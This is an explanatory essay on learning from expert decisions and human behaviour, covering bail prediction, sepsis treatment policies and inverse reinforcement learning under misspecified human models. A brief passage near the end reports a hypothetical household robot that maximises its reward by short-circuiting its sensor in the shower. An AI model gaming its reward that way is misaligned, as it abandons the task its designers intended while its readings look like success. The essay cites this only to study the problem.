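To correct errors that experts share, developers need a target other than the experts' decisions, and the obvious candidate is what happened afterwards. After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law told judges to base this on the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court, so their decisions can be compared with whether released defendants returned. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained a model to predict that risk from a defendant's age, charges and criminal record.

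Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which cases have a recorded outcome. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants with identical records, and 14 of the 70 fail to appear. If the other 30 would have failed to appear at the same rate, the rate for the whole group is 20%. But the judge may have jailed those 30 because of something that isn't in the record, such as how they behaved in the courtroom. If all 30 would have come back, the group's rate is 14%, and if none would have, it is 44%.

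Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, since the courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100 and a strict one releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all recorded, and have the algorithm choose ten of them to jail. Then they compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. The two judges started with similar defendants, so if fewer of the algorithm's 80 fail to appear in court, it has chosen better than the strict judge. This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But it can only test an algorithm that is stricter than the lenient judge, and it can't show what would happen if the algorithm released someone the lenient judge had jailed.

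The best-known results come from a simulation of the whole city, which relies on an assumption about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In the simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. Another finding is easier to trust because it concerns people whom judges did release. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm ranked as riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

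Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, without using any outcomes. When this model chose whom to jail, it did better than the judges but not as well as the model trained on outcomes. Its advantage over the judges suggests that when a judge departed from what judges usually do with similar defendants, the reason was more often noise than useful information from the courtroom. How far it fell short of the model trained on outcomes is a rough measure of the errors that the judges shared. Lewis Goldberg had found a similar advantage in 1970, when he fitted simple formulas to the diagnoses of 29 clinical psychologists. Most of the formulas were slightly more accurate than the psychologists they imitated.

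Some judges do have useful information. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, but the other 10% did better. A model trained to imitate all the judges would learn mostly from the 90% who did worse.

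A judge might also release a risky defendant on purpose, for example because the defendant has a sick child at home. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether the algorithm achieved its gains by worsening other outcomes that judges might care about. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing. These results make it harder to defend the judges' choices as a trade-off, but only with respect to aims that the researchers could measure, and their data did not show whether a defendant had a sick child.

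Statistical methods have improved since 2018, but the basic difficulty remains. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when judges know more than the record contains, the data can only give a range for an algorithm's performance, like the 14% to 44% above. To get a single figure, researchers have to assume that the record contains everything relevant and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second assumption is rarely reasonable, because people always reject the cases they find very easy to reject, so the outcomes of those cases are never observed.

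### Treatment policies for sepsis

In medicine, the outcome often depends on a series of decisions. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Doctors keep up the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that tighten the blood vessels. The right balance between the two is still debated, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that learned a treatment policy from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a teaching hospital in Boston.

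They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and sorted each patient's condition at each step into one of 750 states. A treatment was one of 25 combinations of a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose. From the records, they estimated how often each treatment led from one state to another. Survival for 90 days scored 100 points and death scored minus 100. An algorithm then calculated a policy, which was the treatment with the highest expected score in each state. Because the reward depended on survival rather than on what doctors seemed to want, the policy could differ from the doctors' decisions. It generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than they gave. In test data from 128 other hospitals, patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30%.

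The researchers had to estimate how well the policy would work without treating anyone according to it. They used a method called importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends:

weight of a patient = product over all time steps of [probability that the policy gives the recorded treatment / probability that doctors give it]

The policy's score is then a weighted average of the patients' outcomes. On this measure, which runs from −100 to 100, the AI Clinician scored 84.5 and the doctors 56.9.

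These weights can become extreme. A 72-hour stay has 18 steps. If doctors agreed with the policy half the time, independently at each step, they would agree at all 18 steps for about one patient in 262,000, but the test data contained only 79,073 admissions. The researchers softened the policy so that a single disagreement would shrink a patient's weight instead of reducing it to zero, but the weight still shrinks severely. In practice, agreement isn't independent, and full agreement is probably most common for patients who need little treatment. The score may therefore depend heavily on a small group who were likely to survive anyway.

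Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones, and rose as the doses diverged in either direction. This pattern could appear even if the recommendations had no value, because doctors often give unusual doses to unusually sick patients. It would be good evidence for the recommendations if doctors had diverged from them at random.

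*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter et al., 2019) challenged the claim in the original paper's title. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) describes a "severe evaluation challenge" that affects learned sepsis policies in general. Its remedy is to build the reward partly from indicators in the treatment guidelines, which brings expert opinion back into the standard. Timing can also cause errors. If a four-hour step records a patient's average blood pressure alongside the dose given in the same four hours, some readings may come from after the dose, and the system can learn to treat an effect of the drug as the reason the doctor gave it. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) cites two papers from 2026 on timing errors in clinical reinforcement learning,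 so researchers are still working through problems with the basic set-up eight years after the original paper.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent test. It used importance sampling to compare a newer sepsis model with doctors on 6,928 patients, and the model did significantly better overall. The model did best in simpler cases, where existing guidelines already tell doctors what to do. Its advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems, and this decline was statistically significant. The doctors scored higher in these complex cases, but the uncertainty was too large to say who was better.

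The researchers then gave 228 American critical-care physicians up to six complex cases on paper. A panel of five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment. Without advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47% of the time. The model's single recommendation was optimal only 32% of the time, yet physicians who saw it chose an optimal treatment 56% of the time. They often improved a poor recommendation by moving to a neighbouring dose, and a few wrote that it had made them think harder about the patient. The improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, and the panel's ratings were themselves expert opinion, so the experiment couldn't detect an error that the whole profession shares. Sivaraman and colleagues still say it is unclear whether such systems would improve decisions in practice.

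### What recorded outcomes leave out

Outcomes seem more objective than decisions, but they can mislead a learner in ways that decisions don't. Suppose 100 sepsis patients have identical records, but half of them look much worse at the bedside. A drug helps both groups, and doctors mostly give it to the patients who look worse:

| | 50 who look stable | 50 who look worse |
|---|---|---|
| Number who receive the drug | 10 | 40 |
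| Deaths with the drug | 10% | 40% |
| Deaths without the drug | 20% | 60% |

Of the 50 patients who receive the drug, 17 die. Of the 50 who don't, 14 die. A learner that has only the records will rate the drug as harmful. If it withholds the drug from everyone, 40 of the 100 will die, compared with 31 under the doctors. If an imitator gives the drug to a random half of the patients, matching the rate in the records, 32 or 33 will die. Here copying is slightly worse than the doctors and much better than learning from outcomes. The best policy is to give everyone the drug, in which case 25 would die, but neither learner can discover this from the records. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring unrecorded reasons for decisions also makes evaluations misleading, so the harmful policy could score well in a retrospective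 evaluation.

A learner can also overrate treatments that doctors have rarely tried. Suppose doctors have tried ten unusual doses on five patients each, and the true survival rate is 80% for all of them. The chance that all five patients survive is about 33% for any particular dose, and about 98% for at least one of the ten. A learner that picks the dose with the highest observed survival rate will therefore almost certainly recommend one with a perfect record. Komorowski and colleagues limited this risk by excluding transitions that occurred fewer than five times, but this also meant that their policy could never recommend anything doctors hadn't already tried several times.

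*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes this as a balance between two risks. Imitation stays close to the evidence but ignores outcomes, while maximising the expected outcome leads towards treatments whose effects can't be verified from the records. The paper's system sets the balance each time it selects a treatment, not during training, and writes its explanation afterwards so that the explanation can't influence the choice. But no method can determine from the records what would have happened under a treatment that nobody gave. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) repeats an estimate that sepsis models could reduce mortality from around 13% to around 5%. It also calls the influence of treatment on individual patients "largely unknowable", which is a reason to wait for trials before believing the estimate.

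The usefulness of outcome data also depends on which outcome is recorded. If that is survival at 90 days, a patient who has gone home healthy counts the same as one who is still on a ventilator.

### When copying is enough

A model that copies experts can do better than they do if the right decision is the most common one in each kind of situation, which is a stronger condition than being right most of the time overall. Agreement among experts doesn't establish this, so it needs an independent check, such as following up a random sample of the cases they rejected. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes a method that learns from experts' decisions where they are consistent and from outcomes elsewhere. It applies the method to calls to child-abuse hotlines, where staff see an outcome only if they decide to look into the call. Every call has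 a decision, and in the paper's simulations a model trained on decisions performed just as well when outcomes were missing, while the other methods got worse. But if staff consistently dismiss a type of call that they should follow up, the paper's method will learn to dismiss it too.

The records also have to contain the information the experts used to decide. In the sepsis example, the imitator did slightly worse than the doctors because its data didn't show which patients looked sicker. If more information were missing, the gap would be larger, and lowering the temperature wouldn't close it.

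Long series of decisions are harder to copy than single ones, because an early mistake can put the system in a situation the experts never faced. A driver who always stays in the middle of the lane provides no examples of how to get back to it. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that if an imitator errs with probability ε in the situations an expert reaches, its extra mistakes over *T* steps can grow in proportion to ε*T*², rather than ε*T*. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, this raises the limit on extra mistakes from 1 to 100, so the whole run can go wrong. The chess models may have suffered less from this because weak players often get into bad positions, so the data contained plenty of examples of what to do next.

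Finally, the experts need to have been pursuing the right aim. Bail decisions and sepsis treatment have outcomes that nearly everyone accepts as relevant, so researchers can at least detect some of the errors that experts share. Battlefield triage often has no such outcome, and neither do many of people's comparisons of a language model's answers. Copying the experts may still be useful in those cases if the goal is to do consistently what a profession already does, and if someone other than the system has decided that the practice is worth repeating.

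## What goes wrong when a learner assumes people are nearly rational?

People often plan to skip dessert and then eat it when it arrives. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, explain such reversals with hyperbolic discounting. In a simple version, a reward *r* that is *t* steps away has a present value of

*r* / (1 + *t*)

Suppose dessert is worth 6 to someone and the health benefit of skipping it is worth 10, but the benefit comes three steps later. The two values change as the dessert gets closer:

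| Steps until dessert | Present value of dessert | Present value of health |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| 0 | 6.00 | 2.50 |

A person plans to skip dessert when it is six steps away, then eats it at the table. But inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually assumes exponential discounting, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by the same factor γ, slightly below 1. The ratio between the value of eating dessert and the value of skipping it is then the same however far away the choice is, so the passage of time alone never reverses a plan.

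Suppose a learner sees only the person's choices at the table. With the rationality parameter β at 1, the gap between 6 and 2.5 means the person eats dessert about 97% of the time. The learner assumes noisy rationality and makes no allowance for temptation, so it infers that dessert is worth ln(0.97/0.03), or about 3.5, more than health, but by the person's own undiscounted values, health is worth 4 more than dessert.

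Repetition makes this worse. If the learner starts undecided between dessert being better by 1 and health being better by 1, each dessert the person chooses multiplies the odds in favour of dessert by about 2.7. After five desserts in a row the odds are 148 to 1, and after ten they are about 22,000 to 1.

Watching the person plan would not help much. Delay shrinks both values, so if the person could order six steps in advance, the values would differ by only 0.14, and with β = 1 the person would choose health just 54% of the time. Choices at the table strongly favour dessert, so a learner that pools 100 of them with 100 advance orders counts about 143 desserts and still infers that dessert is better.

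This example treats the undiscounted values as what the person really wants, as Evans and colleagues do. But the person at the table may simply want dessert. Choices alone can't show which is true, a problem that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann developed into an impossibility theorem in 2018. The assumption is most convincing for people who regret what they do, such as the person in Evans and colleagues' example who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

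The learner's mistake may not show up in its predictions, since it expects the person to eat dessert and the person does. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans made a similar point in a 2017 essay on misspecification. Developers can check a model's predictions against behaviour but can't check its inferred values in the same way, so a model can predict well and still be badly wrong about what someone wants. Long-term plans are especially hard to interpret, because people put up with years of unpleasant work for a reward that may never appear in the data. The error matters when a system uses the inferred values in a new situation. If it books next week's meals, it will order dessert every night, although the person would have planned to skip it.

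### Telling temptation from preference

Evans and colleagues built a learner that considers temptation as a possible explanation for people's choices. Their simulated people walk around a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Some are naive and expect their future selves to value things as they do now. Others are sophisticated and predict their own lapses correctly. Alice, who is naive, heads for the café by the shortest route, but it passes a doughnut shop and she goes in. Beth, who has similar tastes but is sophisticated, takes a longer route to avoid the doughnuts.

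The learner starts with many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, discounting, noise and whether they are naive. It works out how likely each would be to take the observed route, and raises or lowers that person's probability accordingly. From Alice's route it infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it. But it can't be worth much more, or she would have walked past the doughnuts.

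In another test, a person ate doughnuts on two trips out of three and took the long route to the café on the other. The learner assigned a probability of 0.59 to this person preferring the café. A model that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café. With a margin of error of seven percentage points, that is too close to an even split to show much. A clearer result came from 120 people who had first seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of Alice's and Beth's routes. Another 71 people, who hadn't seen those two trips, more often suggested a simple preference or a false belief, such as not knowing about a closer doughnut shop. The learner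 also ranked these explanations above temptation.

So the learner interprets behaviour roughly as people do, but that doesn't show that either interpretation is right. The walkers were fictional, so they had no preferences to check the answers against. Evans and colleagues accept that researchers need a better standard than human guesses about other people's preferences.

### Simulated people with known biases

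Simulation provides such a standard, because researchers choose the goals themselves. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan started from the Bellman equation, the usual recipe for perfect planning:

value of situation *s* = the highest, over all actions *a*, of [average over possible next situations *s′* of (*r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ · value of *s′*)]

The value of a situation is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, assuming the person takes the best action. Chan and colleagues created eight biases by changing one part of this calculation at a time. They use "planner" for the whole process that turns someone's rewards into a policy.

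| Part of the calculation | What the biased planner does |
|---|---|
| Choosing the highest value | Sometimes picks a worse action, as in noisy rationality |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Misjudges how much is under its control, or is too optimistic or pessimistic |
| Size of rewards | Weighs losses and gains differently, and responds less and less to larger amounts |
| Adding up rewards over time | Cares mainly about the most intense moment |
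| Discounting | Discounts too steeply, looks only a few steps ahead, or discounts hyperbolically |

They then gave a learner short records of each planner's behaviour and measured how much probability it assigned to the true reward function. In one set of tests, the learner always assumed noisy rationality with β = 10. For planners with other biases, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, if four reward functions are equally likely at the start, a learner with no data assigns 25% to the true one, but a learner that has drawn the wrong conclusion from the data might assign it 1%.

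In one of their examples, which resembles the dessert case, a planner that looks only a few steps ahead goes for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for it to consider. A noisily rational planner would do this only if the distant reward were not much better, so the learner underestimates the distant reward.

When the learner knew the bias, by contrast, it could do better learning from a biased planner than from a perfectly rational one. With 30 steps of behaviour to learn from, this happened in at least one setting for seven of the eight biases. The exception was the distorted sense of gains and losses.

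Bias can help a learner infer people's goals because a rational person may do the same thing whatever their goals. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into a lane with two other cars, and the learner had to work out which of four weights the driver put on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged in much the same way, so the learner gave the true weight a probability of about 25%, no better than a guess. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise, so the learner gave the true weight a probability equivalent to 50%.

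Random mistakes can be informative for a similar reason. If someone always takes the better of two options, their choices show which is better but not by how much. If they choose noisily and β is known, the frequency of their mistakes also reveals the size of the difference.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that IRL generally can't learn enough from people who discount hyperbolically to find the policy that is best for them. So even with the correct discounting formula, a learner can't always solve the dessert problem. It may need other evidence, such as what people say about their plans.

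Chan and colleagues found that a learner with a rough model of a person's bias often did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. In many cases it did much better even when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, steep discounting and planning only a few steps ahead. This is encouraging for developers who know roughly how people's choices go wrong. But each simulated person had a single bias, and most of the environments were tiny. Real people combine several biases, and the researchers point out that nobody has discovered some of them yet.

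### Which errors a human model tolerates

Simulations cover only the biases that someone thought to include. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked a more general question: how can people differ from a learner's human model before its conclusions become wrong? They assumed unlimited data, so that only the human model could cause mistakes. Suppose people turn reward functions into behaviour by a process *g*, but the learner assumes a process *f*. If the true reward function is *R*\*, the learner settles on some *R* that satisfies

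*f*(*R*) = *g*(*R*\*)

The learner's human model *f* is robust to *g*, the way people actually behave, if every reward function *R* that the learner could infer is close enough to the true one, *R*\*. Skalse and Abate used two standards of closeness. The weaker one requires both reward functions to have the same best policies. The stronger one requires them to rank all possible policies in the same order, which matters when a system can't carry out the best policy and must use another. Under either standard, robustness also requires that the learner would succeed if its model were correct, and that people never do anything the model treats as impossible.

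They applied these standards to the three usual models of human behaviour. One of these is causal entropy maximisation, in which a person seeks reward but also gets a bonus for acting unpredictably.

| Human model | Errors tolerated if only the best policies must match | Errors tolerated if the full ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None, and the model can fail even when it is correct |
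| Noisy rationality | Any, as long as people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Causal entropy maximisation | No simple rule | Only a wrong weight on unpredictability |

Noisy rationality does fairly well by the weaker standard. People don't have to follow the exponential formula, as long as the best action in every situation is also the most common. The tired medics described earlier meet this condition, so the learner would still find the right treatment policy. The doctors misled by the word "asthma" and the person at the dinner table don't meet it.

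None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes. The same is true of almost any human model that developers might use instead. The second error includes overlooking a person's false beliefs. If a driver overestimates the brakes, a learner that assumes the driver knows how well they work will misread the driver's goals.

### How small errors become large ones

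A learner that assumes a slightly wrong discount factor can infer a reward function that is far from the true one. Skalse and Abate had supposed otherwise in 2023. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, the learner can't guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate call very large. The same holds for any error about how actions lead to outcomes.

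An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward function includes a reward of 990 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With γ = 0.99, the penalty counts as 990 at the moment of entry, so the two cancel out. They wouldn't change the behaviour of a person with this discount factor, so a learner that assumes γ = 0.99 can't rule them out. But if γ is really 0.98, the penalty counts as only 980, and each visit gives a net reward of 10. If the person's real rewards are all around 1, a system that uses the inferred reward function with the correct discount factor will keep going in and out of the room.

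Small changes in behaviour can also mislead a learner. Skalse and Abate proved that, for every human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including noisy rationality, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can remove any guarantee about the distance between the learned reward and the true one. Nearly equal rewards show why. With β = 1, someone who prefers A by 0.01 picks it 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers B by 0.01 picks A 49.75% of the time. A slight bias, or chance in a small sample, could easily produce that half-point difference between opposite preferences.

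Whether such a mistake matters depends on what the system does next. Choosing B over A once would leave the person only 0.01 worse off. But a powerful system that searches thousands of policies for the one with the highest score could pursue something the person mildly dislikes, and do so everywhere. Skalse and Abate conclude that developers should be cautious when using IRL to learn people's preferences, and should inspect the reward functions it produces. They are less worried about using IRL to imitate behaviour, where the inferred rewards need not match anyone's real goals.

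### When a better human model helps

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) began with a similar warning in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* but reached a more hopeful conclusion. They measured the error in a human model by its KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) from people's real behaviour. They then looked for a small error that would do the most damage.

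The worst case applies to continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel by any angle. If a driver's record includes a turn of exactly 3.217 degrees, one can invent a driver who is extraordinarily likely to choose that exact angle but otherwise behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes. This spike in probability is too narrow to change the driver's overall behaviour much, but it can completely change which goal best explains the recorded turn. With a spike at every recorded action, the squared error in the inferred reward function can exceed half the largest possible error, however small the limit on the KL divergence.

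Hong and colleagues doubt that real people behave like this, since nobody is drawn to 3.217 degrees but not to 3.218. To rule such cases out, they added two assumptions. One is that a single reward function fits the data best. The other, strong log-concavity, requires people's choices to respond to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead them to choose vanilla. Under these conditions,

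average squared error in the reward function ≤ (2/*c*) · average KL divergence

where *c* measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the human model halves this limit, so better psychology leads to a better guarantee.

The guarantee can still be very weak. Hong and colleagues also derived a limit on the KL divergence when the learner has the wrong discount factor. With two actions, rewards no larger than 1, an assumed γ of 0.99 and a true γ of 0.98, the limit is 200. The divergence is only about 0.46 if the learner expects someone to choose A 27% of the time and they actually choose it 73% of the time, so the limit rules out very little for people who plan far ahead. The log-concavity condition also fails in some simple cases, including a navigation problem that Hong and colleagues constructed.

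Their experiments support optimism better than the formula does. In three grid worlds, simulated people chose between a safe reward nearby and a larger one that was harder to reach. Some overestimated their control over where they went, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, small errors in the human model produced only small errors in the inferred reward. The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, both when the simulated pilot misjudged the engines and when it was still learning to fly.

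Hong and colleagues also collected games of Lunar Lander from ten people and trained one imitator on all the games to represent human play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways to reach the landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from this behaviour. At first it assumed the pilot was nearly perfect, which implied that the pad was somewhere else. Its error shrank steadily as the researchers mixed more of the real human policy into its model, with no sign that a small remaining mistake in the model could ruin the result.

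This test is more convincing than another simulation because it used real mistakes rather than designed ones. But it was also easy, because the only unknown was one number, the position of the pad. The researchers already had the human policy, so the human model improved by moving directly towards the right answer. By contrast, a developer who adds loss aversion to a model of someone who is only short-sighted makes the model more elaborate, but not necessarily more accurate. The researchers also pooled the ten players into one policy, which treated them as a single person.

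### Why both conclusions can be right

Skalse and Abate disagree with Hong and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Under Skalse and Abate's definition, a human model fails if the learner would go badly wrong for even one possible reward function. Hong and colleagues consider only the person's actual reward function, and average over the data the person is likely to produce. A learner can therefore do well in nearly every realistic case with a human model that fails Skalse and Abate's test.

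The two papers also measure mistakes differently. If a person prefers A by 0.01 and the learner infers that they prefer B by 0.01, Hong and colleagues treat this as a tiny error because the numbers are close, while Skalse and Abate treat it as the largest error possible because the ranking is reversed. Skalse and Abate argue that how close the numbers are doesn't indicate whether a reward function is safe to optimise, and I find no answer to this in the Lunar Lander results.

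Hong and colleagues do not promise that a system will perform well in new surroundings, because in some environments a small disagreement about rewards can lead to a large difference in results.

The range of goals the learner considers also matters. The payment and charge for the room cause trouble only if the learner treats such an odd reward function as plausible. Skalse and Abate accept that a developer could avoid some of their negative results by ruling out reward functions like this in advance, as long as the true one isn't ruled out too. This was easy in Lunar Lander, because everyone knew that the player wanted to land on a pad and only its position was in doubt. It would be much harder for a system meant to learn what a patient wants out of the rest of their life.

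### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

Developers who don't know which biases people have can at least estimate how far to trust people's choices. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues estimated this separately for three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two series of actions, and decisions about when to stop a robot. A person may find it easy to say which of two routes is better but difficult to steer a robot along either, so there is no reason to expect the same rationality level β for comparisons and demonstrations.

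In a calibration phase, Ghosal and colleagues told the person what to aim for. Because they knew the reward function, they could find the rationality level β that best explained the person's mistakes. They used four reward functions, with five pieces of feedback on each, and then gave the learner five pieces of feedback about a goal it hadn't been given. In simulations with very noisy people, the learner with a fitted β did much better than one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as one given the true value. Fitting β also improved what the learner inferred in tests with real people.

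This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's finding that noisy rationality tolerates any error in β, because they assumed unlimited data. With unlimited data, a wrong β only scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor. With five choices, it also affects how much weight the learner gives each mistake. Suppose A is better by 1, the person's true β is 1, and the learner starts out thinking it equally likely that A or B is better by 1. About one time in eight, the person will pick B in at least three of the five choices. If they pick it exactly three times, a learner with the correct β will be 73% confident that B is better. A learner that assumes β = 10 will be more than 99.99% confident.

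Setting β too low is usually safer than setting it too high. The learner reaches a conclusion more slowly, but if the person makes no mistakes, the true reward function still fits the data at least as well as any other. Too high a β may explain part of the damage that Chan and colleagues found, since their learner assumed β = 10 and so treated choices that were often biased as strong evidence about the reward.

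The best kind of feedback to ask for also depends on β. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations reveal more than comparisons when people are fairly rational, and less when people make many mistakes, even if β is the same for both kinds of feedback. Developers often start with demonstrations and refine the result with comparisons, which may waste effort if people are bad at demonstrating. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and descriptions, so a developer who used them all might have to estimate six values of β.

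Fitting β can make a learner more cautious when people are systematically biased, but it can't correct for the bias. Suppose the researchers somehow knew that health was worth 4 more than dessert to the person at the table, and watched them eat dessert 97% of the time. No positive β makes that likely, so the best fit is β = 0, and the learner would ignore the person's choices. That is better than becoming certain that they prefer dessert, but the learner still learns nothing about what they prefer.

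Calibration also assumes that people pursue an assigned goal about as well as they pursue their own. That seems reasonable for steering a robot across a grid, where the main difficulty is the steering. It is doubtful for choosing a dessert, because someone told to act as if they wanted cake doesn't have to resist a real temptation.

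## Can a learner work out people's goals and biases from behaviour alone?

The learners described so far did best when a researcher told them roughly which bias to expect, but nobody has a complete list of human biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behaviour is enough for a learner to work out both the goals and the biases.

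They split a person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which includes the person's biases. Together these produce the person's policy π:

*p*(*R*) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann make the learner's task as easy as possible by assuming that it already has the person's whole policy, π. It can therefore predict the person's behaviour perfectly, and more observation would add no information. It only has to infer *p* and *R* from π.

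### One drink, three explanations

Imagine a world with a single choice, between tea and coffee, and a person who always takes tea. At least three kinds of people would do this:

| Person | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher reward |
| Person who wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Takes tea out of habit, whatever the rewards |
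| Anti-rational coffee-lover | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower reward |

The same trick works for any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. They call the proof trivial, because a planner can produce the observed policy whatever the rewards are.

Counting the possibilities shows how little a learner can infer from seeing a person take tea. Suppose the person can prefer tea, prefer coffee or be indifferent. A planner assigns either tea or coffee to each of these three preferences, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible planners and 24 combinations of planner and preference. Seeing the person take tea eliminates 12 of them. The remaining 12 include four planners for each preference, so a learner that began by treating all 24 combinations as equally likely still gives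 each preference a one-in-three chance.

A learner can do better only if it starts with assumptions about planners. Suppose it assumes that tea-lovers and coffee-lovers are equally common, and that 90% of people are rational and 10% anti-rational. After seeing the person take tea, it will assign a 90% probability to their liking tea. That figure comes from its starting assumption about rationality, so a thousand more cups of tea wouldn't change it.

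More varied observations don't help either. If the person switches to coffee whenever the tea is cold, they could still want nothing and be acting from habit, or they could prefer cold tea and always choose what they like least. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be without a further premise.

### How much a system could lose

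All three explanations give the same forecast of how much tea a café needs to buy, but which one is right matters for a system that chooses drinks on the person's behalf. Regret, the usual measure of how badly such a system does, is the difference between the reward it collects and the most it could have collected.

If rewards run from −1 to 1, the worst possible regret for one drink is 2, which happens when the system serves a drink worth −1 and the other is worth 1. A system that always serves tea risks a regret of 2, and so does one that always serves coffee. Tossing a coin brings the expected regret down to 1 in either case, but no strategy can guarantee less than that. In general, for any policy π that the system might follow,

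worst regret of π over all reward functions ≥ ½ · worst regret of any policy over all reward functions

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved this for a different problem, in which a machine receives rewards through a faulty sensor. One example is a household robot that gets the maximum reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. If there is no limit on how the sensor could be wrong, the robot can't determine whether to rely on the reading from the shower or the one from baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people by treating a biased person's behaviour as a faulty reading of what the person wants.

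The proof relies on reversing every reward. Let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest totals any policy can get under some reward function, and let *G* be the total the system's policy gets. The system's regret is *M* − *G*. If every reward changes sign, the system gets −*G* and the best possible total is −*m*, so its regret is *G* − *m*. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one is half of that or more. The learner can't rule out either reward function, because both fit all the observed behaviour.

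This result describes the worst case but doesn't show that it is likely. Everitt and colleagues say their version isn't surprising, since they placed no limits on how the sensor might fail. Most people would dismiss the anti-rational coffee-lover as far-fetched, and the obvious way to build that judgment into a learner is to make it prefer simple explanations.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

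Preferring simple explanations, or Occam's razor, works well elsewhere. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, but a scientist who picks a simple one will often predict the next point correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing.

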